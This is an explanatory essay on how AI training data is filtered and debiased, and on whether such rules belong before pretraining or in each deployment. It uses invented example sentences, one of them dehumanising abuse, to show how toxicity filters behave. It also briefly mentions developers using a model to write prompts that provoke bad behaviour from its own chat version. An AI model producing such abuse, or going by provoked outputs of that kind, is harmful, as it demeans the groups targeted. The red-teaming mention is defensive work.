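# Context-Dependent Filtering and Debiasing of AI Training Data

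## How training data is filtered and debiased

Filtering training data means removing unwanted material from the text or images that an AI model learns from. Debiasing means changing the data, the model or its outputs to reduce unwanted differences in how the system portrays or treats social groups. Developers do both to make models less abusive and unfair. They usually set the rules once, before training, for every later use of the model. They could instead set rules separately for each deployment context, meaning a particular task with its own users, place and stakes. Which approach is wiser depends largely on how a model is built and when someone can still change what it has learned.

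### From raw text to a working system

Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The model learns grammar, facts and associations at this stage, which accounts for most of the cost of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports about 47 days of pretraining and roughly nine days for everything afterwards. Building the base model used over 90% of the computing.

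Pretraining produces a base model, which mostly just continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write five more questions. One base model can be turned into many products. For example, the Olmo team made a step-by-step reasoning model and a quicker chat model from the same base model.

Adaptation is any work that fits a base model to a particular use. A company might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or use preference training, which rewards the answers that raters or another model prefer, or only write instructions into the prompt. Engineers call the work up to the end of pretraining "upstream" and everything after it "downstream". The developer, who trains the model, and the deployer, who puts it to use, are often different organisations, and the deployer may never see the training data.

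### The filtering pipeline

Most filters combine a utility function *v*, which gives each piece of text *x* a number, with a selection mechanism, which turns that number into a decision (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*). A toxicity filter typically uses the rule "remove *x* if *v(x)* ≥ *τ*", where *τ* is the threshold. Developers run the filters that need the least compute first, so that those that need more have less text to process.

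Collection usually starts with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from it. They dropped pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, along with pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols or repetition, or not in English. These filters alone removed 84.6% of the documents.

Deduplication comes next, because repeated text wastes computation and makes a model more likely to memorise passages word for word. Exact copies made up two thirds of what the Olmo team had left. To find near-copies, they used MinHash, which splits each document into short overlapping runs of text, converts these into compact numerical fingerprints and compares the fingerprints. Finally, they cut long passages that recurred across the collection, which left about 9.7 billion documents. Deduplication also shifts the balance of the data, because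 a slogan copied onto a million otherwise identical pages counts only once afterwards.

Word lists are the oldest toxicity filter still in wide use. The makers of C4, a web corpus from 2020, deleted every page containing any entry from a public list of "bad words". Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, use the same list for a German model but remove a text only when listed words exceed a ratio of 0.005, or one word in 200. Their rule would keep a thousand-word chapter with three swear words, which the C4 rule would delete. Neither rule catches abuse written in polite words. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that in the filtered C4, a word list marked 0.01% of documents as toxic, while a trained classifier marked 5.75%.

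A toxicity classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to give text a toxicity score, usually between 0 and 1. Its scores depend on whose examples it learned from. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares classifiers trained on Wikipedia discussion pages, news-site comments and tweets, with usual thresholds of 0.5 or 0.6. All of them score a comment without the message it replies to.

The invented sentences below show what the threshold does. The scores are made up too, though the pattern is a familiar one.

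| Sentence | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You vermin should all be driven out." | 0.96 | removed | removed |
| "He called her a stupid cow, and the tribunal awarded her damages." | 0.63 | kept | removed |
| "I'm an idiot, my last change broke the program." | 0.51 | kept | removed |
| "See a doctor if you bleed after sex." | 0.34 | kept | removed |
| "People from that valley were never suited to skilled work." | 0.12 | kept | kept |
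| "Let the bread rest for ten minutes before you slice it." | 0.01 | kept | kept |

At a threshold of 0.8, the filter removes one of the six sentences. At 0.2, it also removes a court report, a programmer's complaint and a piece of medical advice. The sentence sneering at the people of the valley passes at both thresholds because it contains no rude word.

In practice too, the choice of threshold greatly changes how much text a filter removes. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, reports testing two thresholds for removing abusive text from web pages. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content, while a threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Small test models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on benchmarks. The corpus still uses 0.4 because the stricter filter would have left too few tokens,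 so the amount of abusive text left in depended more on the size of the corpus than on any judgement about harm.

Some developers remove a fixed share of documents instead of everything above a fixed score. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers ranked documents by predicted toxicity in each of nine languages and removed the top 5%. This removes the same proportion from a language whose web pages are mostly civil as from one whose pages are not. Others use two thresholds. The toolkit in *CuratorKIT* (2026), which prepares data for adaptation, accepts anything scoring below 0.1, rejects anything above 0.5 and can send anything in between to a language model for further review. Its documentation advises raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal or social science text, a simple form of context-dependent filtering.

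Developers can label or rewrite flagged text instead of deleting it. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching a warning to mildly toxic passages and rewriting the worst ones. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes rewriting a whole corpus before training, which slightly lowers the quality of the text a model then generates. Deletion is simpler, but it discards harmless text that has been flagged by mistake. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 documents that its classifier had scored as severely harmful, of which 61% were benign.

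Quality filters keep text that resembles something the developer values. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and well-regarded web pages from the raw crawl, then favoured crawled pages that resembled the first group. Newer pipelines often use a language model to grade a sample of documents. Gold and colleagues had a language model score 1.4 million documents from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a model that needs less compute to imitate the grades, and kept text scoring 2 or more. Over half of their corpus scored 1 or less and was removed.

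The quality of training data depends on what the model will be used for. When the Olmo team tuned the mixture of sources against tests of mathematics, coding or question answering, they got a different mixture for each skill, and each mixture favoured that skill. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) scores each sample by its estimated effect on the abilities the developers want. The Dolma team concede in a footnote that quality filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". Developers can still have a use in mind when they fix a rule before training, but nobody revisits the rule when the use changes.

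Outsiders often cannot tell which of these filters a company ran. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and sorted the methods for removing harmful content into eight kinds. They found no mention of any method for ten of the models they list, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

### Four ways to debias a model

Filtering removes examples from the training data, while reweighting changes how much each remaining example counts. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about nurses, 900 with "she" and 100 with "he". Counting every "he" sentence nine times evens the totals, but the model then sees the same hundred sentences repeatedly, and anything else peculiar to them also gets more weight. Repetition has limits in practice (Ettinger and colleagues cap it at seven copies), and with a fixed training budget, more weight on one kind of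 text means less on all the others.

Counterfactual data augmentation instead adds new examples by copying each sentence and swapping the words that mark a group. For example, a program given "the nurse said she was tired" adds "the nurse said he was tired". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats this as a main technique for balancing data. It works well for pronouns but poorly for other differences, because a mechanical swap can produce nonsense ("he was pregnant with twins") and because prejudice about class or religion rarely depends on one replaceable word.

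A third approach edits the model's representations instead of the data. Models store words as vectors, long lists of numbers in which related words lie near each other. Averaging the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" with the differences for similar pairs, then scaling the result to length one, gives the gender direction, *g*. For any word vector *w*, the corrected vector is *w* − (*w·g*)*g*, which has no component along *g*. "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he". However, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) recounts work by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showing that words with similar gender stereotypes remain clustered after the correction. "Nurse" may still be near other stereotypically female jobs, so a later system could recover the association from those neighbouring words.

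The last option is to correct the model during adaptation. A deployer can fine-tune on examples of even-handed answers, mask group names in the fine-tuning data, or add a penalty to the training objective. This takes far less compute than pretraining again and lets the deployer tailor the correction to the task. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) compared several such corrections and found that their effectiveness depended on the type of bias, the task and the proportion of biased text in the data. Masking, for instance, helped noticeably when 5% of the added data was biased, but higher proportions needed more complex corrections.

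Researchers measure two kinds of bias to check whether filtering and debiasing have worked. Intrinsic bias is bias inside the model, such as a stronger link between "nurse" and "she" than between "nurse" and "he". Application bias appears when the model performs a task. For example, a program that sorts CVs by occupation might misfile female surgeons more often than male ones. The survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) lists metrics for both kinds, some computed from word vectors and others from task performance. A model can improve on one kind without improving on the other. When a base model's biases carry over into systems adapted from it, researchers call this bias transfer, and its extent is important for deciding where to intervene.

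### Why "toxic" and "biased" have no agreed meaning

Under a widely used 2018 definition by Dixon and colleagues, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition only fits comments made in a discussion. It also leaves readers to decide what is rude, and Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) point out in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that annotators disagree even about "I don't like you". They add that the law may protect a remark that a platform's policy forbids, while two research datasets label it in opposite ways, without anyone being inconsistent. A slur can be an attack, a quotation, a term its targets have reclaimed or the subject of a lecture.

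They propose calling an event toxic when an audience perceives it as breaking the relevant norms and feels stress as a result, rather than treating toxicity as a property of text. This definition explains the disagreements well, but it is hard to apply to pretraining data because the future audience of a scraped web page is unknown. A narrower community can at least write its own rules. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) describes a rubric for software engineering under which calling one's own work "stupid" is not toxic, so a filter that followed it would not remove the programmer's sentence in the table above.

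"Bias" is just as hard to define. Stranisci and Hardmeier, drawing on earlier work, distinguish representational harm, the negative portrayal of a group, from allocative harm, which in their usage includes a group's absence from the data. Deleting hostile pages about a minority may reduce representational harm but increase allocative harm. It can also be unclear what an unbiased answer would be. A model that expects a nurse to be a woman may accurately reflect the workforce, which is useful to a labour economist but objectionable in a hiring tool. Some mathematical standards of fairness cannot be met at the same time, except in special cases.

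### One sentence in four uses

Take the first sentence in the table, "You vermin should all be driven out", and suppose that four organisations build on the same base model.

A forum's moderation tool has to recognise an insulting sentence, even when users misspell it to evade detection, but leave alone a user who quotes it in a complaint. A tutoring system for ten-year-olds should never produce the sentence, though a pupil may ask what it means or report that a classmate said it. A translation system has to preserve the insult's full strength, because softening it would be a mistranslation, for example when a court is reading a threatening letter.

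In the historian's archive search, the sentence comes from an 1890s newspaper, and the historian is looking for exactly this kind of language. Arnett and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier built for the modern web on public-domain books and newspapers. It gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted to words like "fear" and "army". Their own scale runs from 0, for an objective mention of a stereotype, to 3, for open promotion of hatred. The newspaper's editorial would score 3, and a history book quoting it would score 0.

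Both thresholds in the table remove the sentence, so the four organisations cannot settle their differences by adjusting the threshold. A fixed rule either deletes it for all of them or keeps it for all of them. A context-dependent rule would let the tutor's makers exclude it and the archive's makers keep it, but pretraining is too expensive to repeat for each customer, and a deployer cannot easily restore what the developer removed. The four uses clearly require different outputs, but it is less clear that they require different training data. The tutor might be safest on a model trained without the sentence, or on one that was trained on it and learned what is wrong with it. The developer must either delete the sentence before knowing which of the four uses the model will serve, or leave it in and rely on each deployer to deal with it.

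## The case for deciding before training

Most people who want developers to act before training object to how developers gather text, not just to individual sentences like the one about vermin. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) made the best-known version of this argument, at a time when the largest models were trained on several hundred gigabytes of web text. It argues that developers were already collecting more text than anyone could describe.

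### Deciding what to put in

A crawl of billions of pages can still leave many people out, and Bender and colleagues describe how this happens. Some people have no internet access. OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of the site's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Harassment drives other people off the big platforms. They may write elsewhere, as some older people do on blogs about age discrimination, but crawlers are less likely to reach these blogs because fewer sites link to them. Filters then exclude more people, since a list of "bad words" meant to remove pornography also removes pages that LGBTQ people write for one another.

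The paper proposes that teams begin by "deciding what to put in", instead of taking whatever the web supplies and weeding out the worst. A team would budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as that budget can cover. The documentation would explain why the team chose the text, which uses suit the model and whom its errors could hurt. Teams that collect first and describe later incur what the paper calls documentation debt, meaning they have datasets too large to document afterwards.

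Timing is central to the proposal. Bender and colleagues want teams to hold a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the project has failed and work backwards to the causes, and to ask the people it may affect what they value. Both work best early, because researchers are less likely to change course once they have committed to a design. Documentation also helps after something has gone wrong. If a biased model sorts job applications, neither the applicant nor the employer is likely to see the bias, and without a record of the training data nobody can look for its source.

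The limit on collection is hard to reconcile with how developers now work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 13.7 trillion unique tokens of training text for a large open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Someone reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 87,000 years to read them all. A developer can document text without reading all of it, by recording sources, languages and filters and using classifiers to label topics. But an archivist would keep a much more detailed record, and a developer that insisted on that level of detail would have to train on far less text than its competitors.

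### A convenience sample is also a choice

Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, makes a different argument for curation. She uses the word for any choice about what goes into a dataset, whether it concerns what people say, how they say it or who is speaking, so every developer curates, including one who downloads whatever is easiest to get.

Rogers starts from the fact that any training set is a sample. One reviewer of her paper objected that modern datasets are so large that they are "the entire data universe". She replies that these datasets leave out most speech, nearly everything on closed platforms and the words of people with little access to technology, and that collecting all of it would be unethical and illegal. A sample reflects the habits and values of the speakers it comes from. Text collected only in London would misrepresent British English, and a web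 crawl likewise cannot capture "language in general", because there is no such thing.

A model produces text that resembles its training data, and people pick up vocabulary and assumptions from what they read, whether a person or a model wrote it. GPT-3 was already generating 4.5 billion words a day in 2021. Developers therefore influence how people talk and think through the data they choose, even if they never considered this effect. In Rogers's view, they can decide only how much thought to give it.

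This refutes the idea that leaving the data alone is neutral, but it doesn't show that thinking harder produces better data, since someone also compiled the list of bad words deliberately. It also doesn't settle when that thinking should happen, because choosing examples for fine-tuning is curation too, and Rogers intends her argument to cover that stage. She accepts Yoav Goldberg's point that some models should reflect language as people use it, and she treats the choice between better data and algorithmic correction as an empirical question. But she adds that correction saves less work than it seems to, because checking that a system suppresses slurs still requires someone to define them, build a test set and make sure it doesn't overlap with the training data.

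Neither paper asks for one fixed rule. Rogers says that inflicting one set of values on everyone is "to be avoided at all costs". Her example is skin tone. People in both India and the United States discriminate by it, but it stands for race in the United States and for ethnicity, caste and class in India. She wants developers to publish their choices and revise them as users' preferences change. Bender and colleagues want datasets "suited for the tasks at hand", and they say that nobody can judge whether a text is appropriate without considering a particular social setting. They also worry about "value-lock", in which a model keeps repeating older attitudes after a social movement has changed how people talk. A filter that developers never revise would also keep applying older attitudes.

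Both papers defend something closer to a context-dependent rule applied early, in which developers choose a model's purpose and then choose its data. This advice is difficult to follow for the developer of a general-purpose model. Bender and colleagues answer that a developer who can't foresee every use can still study the likely ones. Justifying a single rule for all later uses requires further arguments, and the better ones are practical.

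### What deployers can see and change

Many deployers never retrain the model they use. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams running AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models without training them further. The teams said that further training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it for each new version of the model. In the accompanying survey, 38% of practitioners ranked technical performance as their top priority, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Most of these teams therefore seem unlikely to check for stereotypes.

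The sample is small, leans towards the Americas and the researchers' own contacts, and dates from 2025. The teams also mostly bought finished products, which the developer had already adapted after pretraining, and wrote their own prompts on top, sometimes very long ones with many safeguards for outside customers. Their habits are a good reason for the developer to fix problems before release, but a weaker reason to fix them before pretraining, since the developer could act at any point in between. Acting before pretraining matters more for open-weight models, where a deployer can undo later corrections.

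Deployers who want to correct a model often don't know what they are correcting. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on the sharing site Hugging Face and 95 who build software with such models. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully document more than 80% of their models, and time pressure was the most common reason for incomplete documentation. Among the software builders, 45% named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing where a model came from. Hidden bias was a top-three worry for 32% of publishers and 20% of builders, though with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. When people in either group suspected a flaw in a base model, they mostly tested how their own system behaved, which finds only the problems they think to test for.

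A fix made before training also applies to every application built on the model. If a leaked spreadsheet in the training data lists the home addresses of a few thousand private people, the developer can delete it once. Otherwise, a thousand deployers would each have to discover that the model can reproduce the addresses and find a way to prevent it, and some would fail. However, applications built on one model may also share its flaws. A filter that removes medical advice about bleeding after sex removes it for a clinic as well as a tutoring service. This argument for filtering before training is therefore most convincing for material that no application needs.

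### A minimum common to all uses

One position is that developers should remove a small set of material from the training data of every general-purpose model. A broader position is that they should also decide for everyone how much abuse and stereotyping the data may contain. The first position requires much less agreement. Material belongs in the set if no legitimate application needs a general model to have learned from it, and if people can identify it without first resolving a dispute about values.

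Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest case. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection organisation Thorn, point out that the law generally bars developers from viewing the material or training on it, which also rules out many of the usual ways to fix a model later. Engineers normally teach a model to avoid something by training it on examples, then check the result by trying to make the model produce it. In the United States, deliberately generating such an image is a crime even for a safety tester. Police and authorised reporting hotlines can hold the images and use them to build detection tools, so a general-purpose model does not need them.

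Developers look for abuse imagery with lists of known websites, classifiers and hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Hotlines share the hashes of known images, so a developer can check its own files against them without anyone having to look at a picture. But new images have no hash on the list, classifiers make mistakes, and people who check the results risk trauma. Researchers have found abuse imagery in datasets used to train popular models. According to Kale and colleagues, it is still unknown whether removing 99.9% of this imagery would stop a model from learning to produce it.

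Even complete removal might not be enough, because models combine what they learn. Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blonde people and, separately, pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then generate blonde people in glasses without having seen any. In related work they cite, researchers used glasses as a stand-in for nudity and removed 94% of the pictures of children from the training data. The model could still draw children in glasses. So a developer who wants to prevent the illegal combination has a reason to remove lawful adult images as well. The rule then goes beyond the minimum, because a moderation tool may have to recognise such images and automatic filters can confuse them with medical ones.

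The broader filter seems to do little harm to image models. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports no systematic loss of quality from removing unsafe images before training, although its measures track overall quality and fit to the caption and could miss a loss confined to, say, medical illustration. Models still produced unsafe images after every flagged image was removed from the training pool, at a rate of 23.1% when the pool contained real images instead of synthetic ones, and later fine-tuning reduced the safety benefit.

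Private data also belongs in the minimum, though slightly less clearly, because someone has to decide who counts as a public figure. Rogers observes that people want a model to remember facts about presidents and forget those about private citizens, and she cites an experiment in which GPT-2 reproduced contact details that had appeared on only a few web pages. Those details were already public, but Bender and colleagues argue that a model that repeats them does further harm by giving people another way to find them. A developer can usually blank out a telephone number and keep the rest of the page, so little is lost.

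The table applies the two conditions to five kinds of material, using the moderation tool, the translation system and the archive search from the earlier example.

| Material | Who would lose if every developer removed it | Agreement on what counts |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | No lawful general-purpose product | High; illegal in most countries |
| Private people's contact details | Almost nobody | Fairly high, with disputes over public figures |
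| Lawful pornography | Moderation tools, some health services | Moderate; art and medicine blur the line |
| Slurs and abuse | Possibly the moderation tool, translator and archive | Low |
| Stereotypes about groups | Possibly the archive and social researchers | Very low |

The first two rows are a defensible minimum for a fixed standard. Competing developers could even share the filters for those rows, since none of them gains from having the material. A full standard would also have to cover the last two rows, where the likely losses are greater and people disagree about what they are looking for.

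### What developers filtered in 2026

At Reflection, at least, current practice is closer to the minimum than to the full standard. Before pretraining Beam, the company removed duplicates and near-duplicates, deleted or redacted several categories of personal data, and filtered out adult content. It says it will add detection tailored to individual harms later. Reflection describes these filters in one paragraph, without giving thresholds or counts of what was removed, and doesn't mention a toxicity classifier or debiasing. Much more of the safety work came after pretraining, when the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of the harmless ones.

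The quality filters get far more attention, and they show what can go wrong with a uniform rule. Reflection ran the usual tests for length, symbols and repetition over the mathematics, code and science pages it had selected from the web and found that they would have thrown away 80–88% of the tokens in each group, about 1.8 trillion in all. So the company first sorted English-language pages into mathematics, code, science and everything else, and developed separate filters for each. It compared candidate filters by efficiency, defined for a filter *F* as

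*e(F)* = (average quality of what remains − average quality before) / share of tokens removed.

If removing 20% of the tokens raises the average score from 2.0 to 2.3, the efficiency is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Removing pages at random gives an efficiency of about zero. A language model assigned the quality scores by following instructions that staff had written for each subject, so the formula can compare filters only after someone has decided what good text is, as Rogers would expect. These filters are still fixed rules because, although they vary with the kind of text, they stay the same however a deployer uses Beam. They show that a developer can fix a rule early without applying one threshold to everything. A developer could, for instance, judge court reports and forum posts by different standards of abuse.

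Expert opinion on filtering has become more favourable, but only as a way to limit some undesired capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, described harmful pretraining data as affecting safety "sometimes positively and sometimes negatively". It listed scale, faulty filters, the number of languages on the web and damage to data quality as obstacles to curation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering "an effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities". For example, a model trained on virology papers may be better able to help with dangerous biology.

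That success may not carry over to toxicity and bias. Specialist knowledge sits in a fairly small number of documents, and a model trained on none of them will have difficulty reconstructing it. But stereotypes are spread thinly through ordinary news stories, novels and job advertisements, most of which no developer would want to delete, so removing the worst pages leaves the association between nurses and women largely intact.

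Upstream rules are also expensive to test. Measuring a filter's effect requires training one model with it and another without it, which developers can rarely afford at full size. Reflection tested changes on a series of smaller models and learned little from the smallest. Its full pretraining run used 6,144 processors for nearly four weeks. If a clinic discovers after release that a filter removed medical text its service depended on, the developer can try to add the material back in later training, or the clinic can wait for the next model.

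## The case for a broad base model corrected in each use

Supporters of broad base models want the developer to train on language roughly as people use it, and whoever adapts the model to a task to correct it for that task. If a filter deletes medical text, for example, a clinic that needs a model trained on that text has to wait for the next one. The clinic would have done better if the developer had kept the text and let each customer decide what to suppress. Supporters think many disputes over offensive or prejudiced text are similar. They see a base model as a component, which can have faults as long as the people who build with it know about them and can fix them.

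### Slurs are part of the language

Yoav Goldberg, whose work with Hila Gonen showed how stereotypes survive in corrected word vectors, made the argument in a short essay, *A Criticism of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"* (Goldberg, 2021). He endorsed most of the paper by Bender and colleagues but thought they took a political position without admitting it. As he read the paper, they assumed that a model should reflect the world as they would like it to be. He considered a model that reflects language as people use it at least as valid.

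Goldberg's main example is a model with no slurs in its vocabulary or training text. Such a model leaves out part of the language and makes a poor moderation tool, because it lets through abuse it cannot recognise. Current models split unfamiliar words into pieces, so they can process a slur they were never trained on, but they can only infer its force from the words around it. Goldberg made the same case for subtler patterns, such as the phrase "woman doctors" or the coded language of political speeches. Scholars who compare texts from different sources, or study past societies through their writing, need a model that has learned these patterns. Novelists use slurs too, and he asked why a model should not write the kind of misogynist story that Charles Bukowski wrote.

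Goldberg accepted that such output is inappropriate in some settings, perhaps most. But he doubted that it should be fixed in the language model rather than in the application, and he doubted even more that one fix should cover every case.

Rogers agreed with part of this. Rogers wrote that someone studying how people talk should not tamper with a representative sample, but that the sample has to represent the people being studied. GPT-2's training text can show how Reddit users see the world, but little about anyone else. Most developers also want a system that performs a task, and the frequencies found in natural language may not suit it. People's everyday questions are mostly about the time and the weather, so a question-answering system trained on them in their natural proportions would have few harder examples to learn from.

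A commenter on the essay made the same point, crediting Emily Bender with the observation that web text is not a natural sample of language. The commenter thought the web's skew distorts a model more than removing bad language does. Models may also exaggerate what they learn. If 70% of the sentences about nurses in a corpus use "she", a model that always picks the most likely pronoun will write "she" every time, so even a perfect sample would not guarantee output that matches real usage.

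These replies refute the claim that an unfiltered crawl accurately represents how people use language. They are weaker against the example of the moderation tool, which needs enough slurs in its training data to recognise them, regardless of how often people use them. Goldberg's case is therefore stronger when it rests on what applications need.

Other readers thought Goldberg had attacked a proposal that Bender and colleagues never made. The passage he criticised is largely conditional and describes what could follow if a model produces abusive text and people read it. The day after posting, Goldberg added that he had read the passage as a prescription. He thought his view and the paper's were easy to reconcile if the passage was only advice to careful users, who would then decide for themselves what to keep. That reading fits the paper's call for datasets suited to their tasks. The remaining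 disagreement is about general-purpose models, whose developers have no single task to suit the data to.

### Why Gopher's developers preferred later correction

DeepMind's researchers made a more practical version of the argument in 2021, when they described Gopher, a large language model. They thought developers could tackle some harms during pretraining, including leaks of private information and poor performance in some languages, but that many others might be easier to deal with downstream.

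One reason to correct a model in each use was speed. Large models are expensive to train, so developers do it rarely, and a mistake made in pretraining takes a long time to correct. Meanwhile, facts and social values change, and researchers learn more about preventing harm. Developers may also discover that a filter removed text by or about a marginalised group. Adapting a trained model is much quicker, as the Olmo team's schedule showed, and a deployer can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon.

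The team also argued that safety depends on the application, as with the tutor and the translation system in the earlier example. One of its tests shows how hard it is to judge a model without a use in mind. Gopher often produced words like "flee" and "escape" when describing Syria. A developer could force the model to write equally cheerfully about every country, but that might erase history and politics from its descriptions. A refugee charity would want the model to associate Syria with fleeing, but a school using it to write about Syrian cooking might not.

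If correction happens in each application, companies can also sell different corrections in different places. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast that providers would "shapeshift" a single model to display different biases in different markets, and he expected the result to be "extraordinarily messy" (quoted in Willison, 2022). A provider that can correct a model for each use may not correct it well, and could as easily tune it to suit local prejudices.

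The third reason was that one model can both write text and check it. It should not produce abuse when writing, but it needs exposure to abuse to check for it. If the developer leaves abusive text in the training data, engineers can fine-tune one copy for each role. The Gopher team had also used the model to write questions that provoked bad behavior from its own chat version, a task for which some toxicity is useful. They suggested that the same division applies to honesty, where a developer may want both a truthful writer and a good lie detector.

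Jacob Buckman had made a similar argument earlier that year in a post called *Fair ML Tools Require Problematic ML Models*. According to Rogers, Buckman and Goldberg suggested that developers could use hate speech and slurs to build a representation of what they want to avoid, then use it to find and block such text as a model generates it. On this account, deleting the examples from the training data removes the means of recognising such text.

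Some simple arithmetic shows when this argument works. Let *a* be the share of a model's drafts that are abusive and *m* the share of abusive drafts that the checker misses. If the application discards every draft the checker flags, and the checker seldom flags harmless ones, then

*share of abusive replies reaching users ≈ a × m*.

Suppose that an unfiltered model writes abuse in *a* = 2% of its replies, and a checker built from it misses *m* = 5% of that abuse. About one reply in a thousand is then abusive and gets past the checker. If filtering the training data halves *a* to 1%, but a checker built from the filtered model misses 40% of abuse, that rises to four in a thousand. Filtering helps only if it reduces *a* by a larger factor than it increases *m*. These numbers are invented, but *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that toxicity filtering made a model both less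 likely to write toxic text and worse at identifying it.

The calculation assumes that the writer and the checker come from the same base model, but they don't have to. The makers of the children's tutor could use a model trained on heavily filtered data to write, and another company's model, trained on unfiltered data, to check the drafts. Buckman's argument therefore shows that somebody has to keep the abusive text, but not that every developer should.

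Gopher's developers admitted that the case could be refuted, because any claim that a particular harm is best handled downstream is empirical. If nobody can correct the harm there in practice, they wrote, the mistake stays in place until someone trains the next model. Tests of whether bias survives adaptation therefore matter a great deal. The developers also accepted a share of the responsibility for ensuring that applications built on Gopher received the corrections they needed.

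### Llama 2 and what Meta did next

Meta put the argument into practice in 2023 with Llama 2, a family of open-weight models. The company excluded websites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals, but it did not scrub toxic text from the training data. It wanted to make the models useful for more tasks, including hate speech detection, and to avoid erasing demographic groups from the data by filtering too hard. Meta also observed that models trained on less aggressively filtered text needed fewer examples in safety training to reach a reasonable standard, which implies that leaving abuse in can make the later correction easier.

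Meta measured some of what it had left in its training data. It ran a toxicity classifier on each line of a 10% sample of the English text and averaged the scores for each document. About 0.2% of documents scored 0.5 or higher, but averaging hides isolated abuse. A page with one line scoring 0.95 and nineteen lines scoring 0.02 has an average of about 0.07, well below that threshold. Meta also found that, of the documents containing any of the pronouns it looked for, 51% used "he" or a related form and 28% used "she" or a related form.

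Leaving the text in may have made Llama 2 more likely to produce toxic output. On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model produces toxic text about social groups, the four Llama 2 base models did so between 21% and 26% of the time, compared with about 15% to 23% for the other open models Meta tested. Meta speculated that its light filtering might explain why Llama 2 did no better than the others. But the models differed in many ways besides their filters, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of filtering.

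Meta's condition was that deployers use the base models carefully and only after "significant safety tuning". Its own chat version shows how much work that tuning can take. Annotators wrote prompts designed to provoke bad answers, and Meta trained the model on safe replies to them. It trained a second model to score replies for safety and used the scores in preference training. Engineers also generated safer replies by instructing the model to be a safe and responsible assistant, then trained it to give those replies without the instruction. A small company could start from the finished chat version, but few could repeat this work on the base model for their own use. Meta also could not easily tell whether someone who had downloaded the weights had met the condition.

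Meta no longer relies on outside developers to make its current model, Muse Spark, safe. According to *Life After Llama*, a news report on Meta's move away from open weights, people use the model through Meta's own apps, and selected partners have access to a preview. The report lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes protections at every stage, from filtering the training data to safety training and guardrails in the product. Before adding safeguards, Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological threats. According to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta had to put safeguards in place and confirm that they worked before release. Meta can enforce this condition because it is now both the developer and the main deployer, whereas it could only recommend such a condition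 to users of Llama 2.

This doesn't mean that Meta has changed its mind about toxic text. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), prepared for the European market, mentions "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings" and measures to keep out illegal content. The company's transparency pages also mention removing duplicates and low-quality content and applying safety safeguards. Neither description defines toxicity or gives a threshold or a count of what Meta removed. Meta describes its behavioural training in more detail. It has turned its guidelines into testable principles and trained Muse Spark on the reasons behind them, so that the model can handle situations that no specific rule covers.

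Anthropic has tested filtering for a similarly narrow purpose. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities. Reflection's filters for Beam were also narrow. These developers have moved away from leaving everything in the training data, but their published accounts do not show a return to broad filtering for abuse and stereotypes.

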